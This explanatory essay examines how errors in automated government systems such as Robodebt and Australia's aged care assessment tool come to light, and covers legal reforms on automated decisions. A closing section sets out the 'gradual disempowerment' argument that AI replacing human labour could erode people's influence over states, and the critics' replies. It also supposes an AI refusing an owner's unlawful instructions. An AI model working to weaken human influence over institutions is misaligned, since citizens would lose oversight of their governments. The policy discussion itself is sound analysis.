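Reporters learned how systems worked from people, such as the Centrelink worker who explained Robodebt's faults, and from accidental disclosures, such as Rotterdam's release of its training data. An agency with fewer staff has fewer people who understand a system well enough to explain its faults, and better software would make accidental disclosures rarer.

Public registers could replace some of that knowledge, but agencies have been slow to disclose even that a system exists. In January 2026 the Australian information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published a policy on it.

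From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law requires organisations to state in their privacy policies the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of significant decisions those programs make or help make. According to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making* (2026), they need not disclose commercially confidential information about the systems. Agencies often buy software from private companies, so that exclusion could cover some of the most important details. A reporter could learn from such a disclosure which agency to ask, but not how often its program is wrong.

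Published rules help more. On 6 October 2026 the aged care department released some of the rules its tool uses. If the published rules are complete, a reporter or a family could use them to calculate the result for a given set of answers. The Ombudsman thought it was still unclear whether the rules allowed proper independent scrutiny. AI tools could make this kind of work much cheaper for a small newsroom, but they could not help with a program that an agency refuses to release.

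### The people harmed

Claimants exposed Robodebt by discovering that strangers had received the same kind of wrong bill. Applying one automated rule to everyone makes such discoveries easier, because it produces the same error everywhere. In aged care, many people asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened, and the tool placed them on a lower level of support, which is strange enough for people to notice and tell others about. Requests for help from advocates rose by half, and the department had received 834 requests for review by July 2026.

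Much of this correction depended on people knowing how things had worked before. Someone who received more help when they were healthier has a reason to doubt the result, much as England's pupils could compare their grades with the ones their teachers had proposed. In ten years, most applicants will never have had a person decide their case, so they will have nothing to compare the software's answer with.

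A program that calculates each disabled person's budget from many details could get thousands of budgets wrong without any two people seeing the same mistake. The government could also adjust the program every few weeks, so people with the same needs who applied at different times would get different amounts without being able to see why.

AI help for claimants would counter some of this. A chatbot can explain a letter, find the relevant law and draft a request for review, which many people harmed by Robodebt could not afford to pay for. An advice centre could use similar software to search thousands of clients' letters for the kind of pattern that #NotMyDebt's volunteers found by reading stories one by one. Analysing a system for a lawsuit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and if AI reduced that cost, more lawsuits would be worth bringing.

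If appeals were easier to file, agencies would also receive many more of them. Long queues built up in Michigan and the Netherlands even without chatbots, and an agency facing longer ones would probably automate its reviews too. That could work if the reviewing software were independent of the original, but software that used the same rules would repeat the original error and make the decision look as if someone had checked it.

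### Front-line staff

Staff are often the first in an agency to see errors, as Centrelink workers were with Robodebt. They can also notice that a result makes no sense, because they have met the person or handled many similar cases. When Michigan laid off its fraud investigators, it lost many of the people who could have noticed what MiDAS was doing.

With the aged care tool, a professional still conducts the interview but no longer makes the decision. Assessors say the tool "handcuffs" their judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They cannot change a result they think is wrong, but they can tell their managers, a senator or a reporter, and their complaints have helped make the tool a public issue. If software also conducted the interview, nobody with clinical training would be present to disagree with the result.

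The government removed the override to make results consistent across thousands of people, which is a reasonable aim. Assessors differ, and some would probably raise the level of anyone who pleaded with them. But an agency can allow overrides and require a written reason for each. It could then track how often professionals disagree with the software and about which kinds of people. A sudden rise in overrides for patients with dementia, for example, would be an early warning. By removing the override, the government also lost this way of finding mistakes.

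Staff are an unreliable safeguard, though. Many kept quiet about Robodebt, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own. The Point, citing documents released under freedom of information, says public servants have admitted to witnessing at least 554 instances of corruption they did not report. A program that records every case where it departs from the published rules would be a more reliable source of evidence than a frightened employee, but someone still has to read the records and be willing to act on them.

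### New rules on automated decisions

Governments could write some of these safeguards into law. The royal commission suggested in 2023 that Australia consider a legal framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Progress since then has been slow, and Europe has postponed or loosened some of its rules.

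| Measure | What it would change | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government's framework | Common rules for federal agencies that automate decisions | Still under consultation in September 2026 |
| Chaney's bill | People would learn when software had decided, officials could override it, and the Ombudsman would oversee a public register | Introduced on 7 September 2026; the government is unlikely to support it |
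| Senate's aged care bill | The tool would have to "support, not replace" assessors' judgement | Passed the Senate; had not passed the lower house by July 2026 |
| EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems | Logs, technical documentation and human oversight for AI used in areas such as benefits | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | More decisions by software alone, with a right to human review | Passed in 2025 |

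The EU postponed the AI Act duties that would have required agencies to keep several of the records that deeper automation makes possible. The law postponing them took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the AI Act does not cover programs that only follow rules written by people, the postponement delays protection against learned models such as Rotterdam's but probably makes no difference for Robodebt's averaging or the aged care tool.

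Britain's 2025 Act relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Previously, an organisation could generally leave a significant decision about a person to software alone only if the person had consented, a contract required it or another law allowed it. Organisations may now do so more widely, but they must tell people about the decision, let them contest it and let them ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, which many disability claims include. The change may matter less to benefit offices than to companies, since other laws already allowed agencies to automate some decisions. As Michigan's cases showed, a right to human review protects only the people who ask for it, and this is the change's main weakness.

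### When a state needs people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a more general reason to worry about correction. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work and take part. As AI gradually replaced human labour and thinking, people would lose influence over those institutions, even without a sudden takeover by machines. A state that no longer relied on its citizens' work would have less reason to represent them, and AI would give it more power to shape their beliefs. The nearest existing comparison is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people.

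Critics have objected to several parts of this. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that society could deal with problems as they emerged, and considers other dangers from AI more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for leaving out the mechanisms that would lead to disaster. A comment on the version of *Gradual Disempowerment* posted on the forum LessWrong asks for more concrete scenarios and firmer evidence.

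The scandals are not a test of the claim about whole economies, because most citizens in these countries still worked, paid taxes and voted. But they show how governments treat people they depend on very little. Benefit claimants cost the treasury money and had little influence over it, and several governments ignored their complaints for years. The claimants eventually got money back through courts and parliaments that gave them rights regardless of their economic importance. That counts against the idea that a state answers only to people it needs. But the judges, lawyers, senators and reporters who enforced those rights had jobs that AI might one day do, and voters could still replace the government.

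The argument about aligned AI depends on whose wishes the system follows. Robodebt's software did what the department wanted, and a more capable program with the same aim could have billed more people with fewer mistakes in its letters. An AI system that followed the law instead of its owner's instructions might have refused to raise the debts, unlike the officials who had read the legal advice and said nothing. But governments would have to choose to buy such a system, and Human Services had little reason to want one in 2015.

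The suggestion that society can respond as problems emerge fits England's exam grades well and the Dutch childcare affair badly. Aged care is a current example of a problem that emerged publicly. Assessors have complained that they cannot override the tool, and a majority of senators have voted to let them. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee has also urged an immediate change in the law to allow overrides. The Ombudsman was still recommending such a change in October 2026, almost a year after the tool became compulsory.
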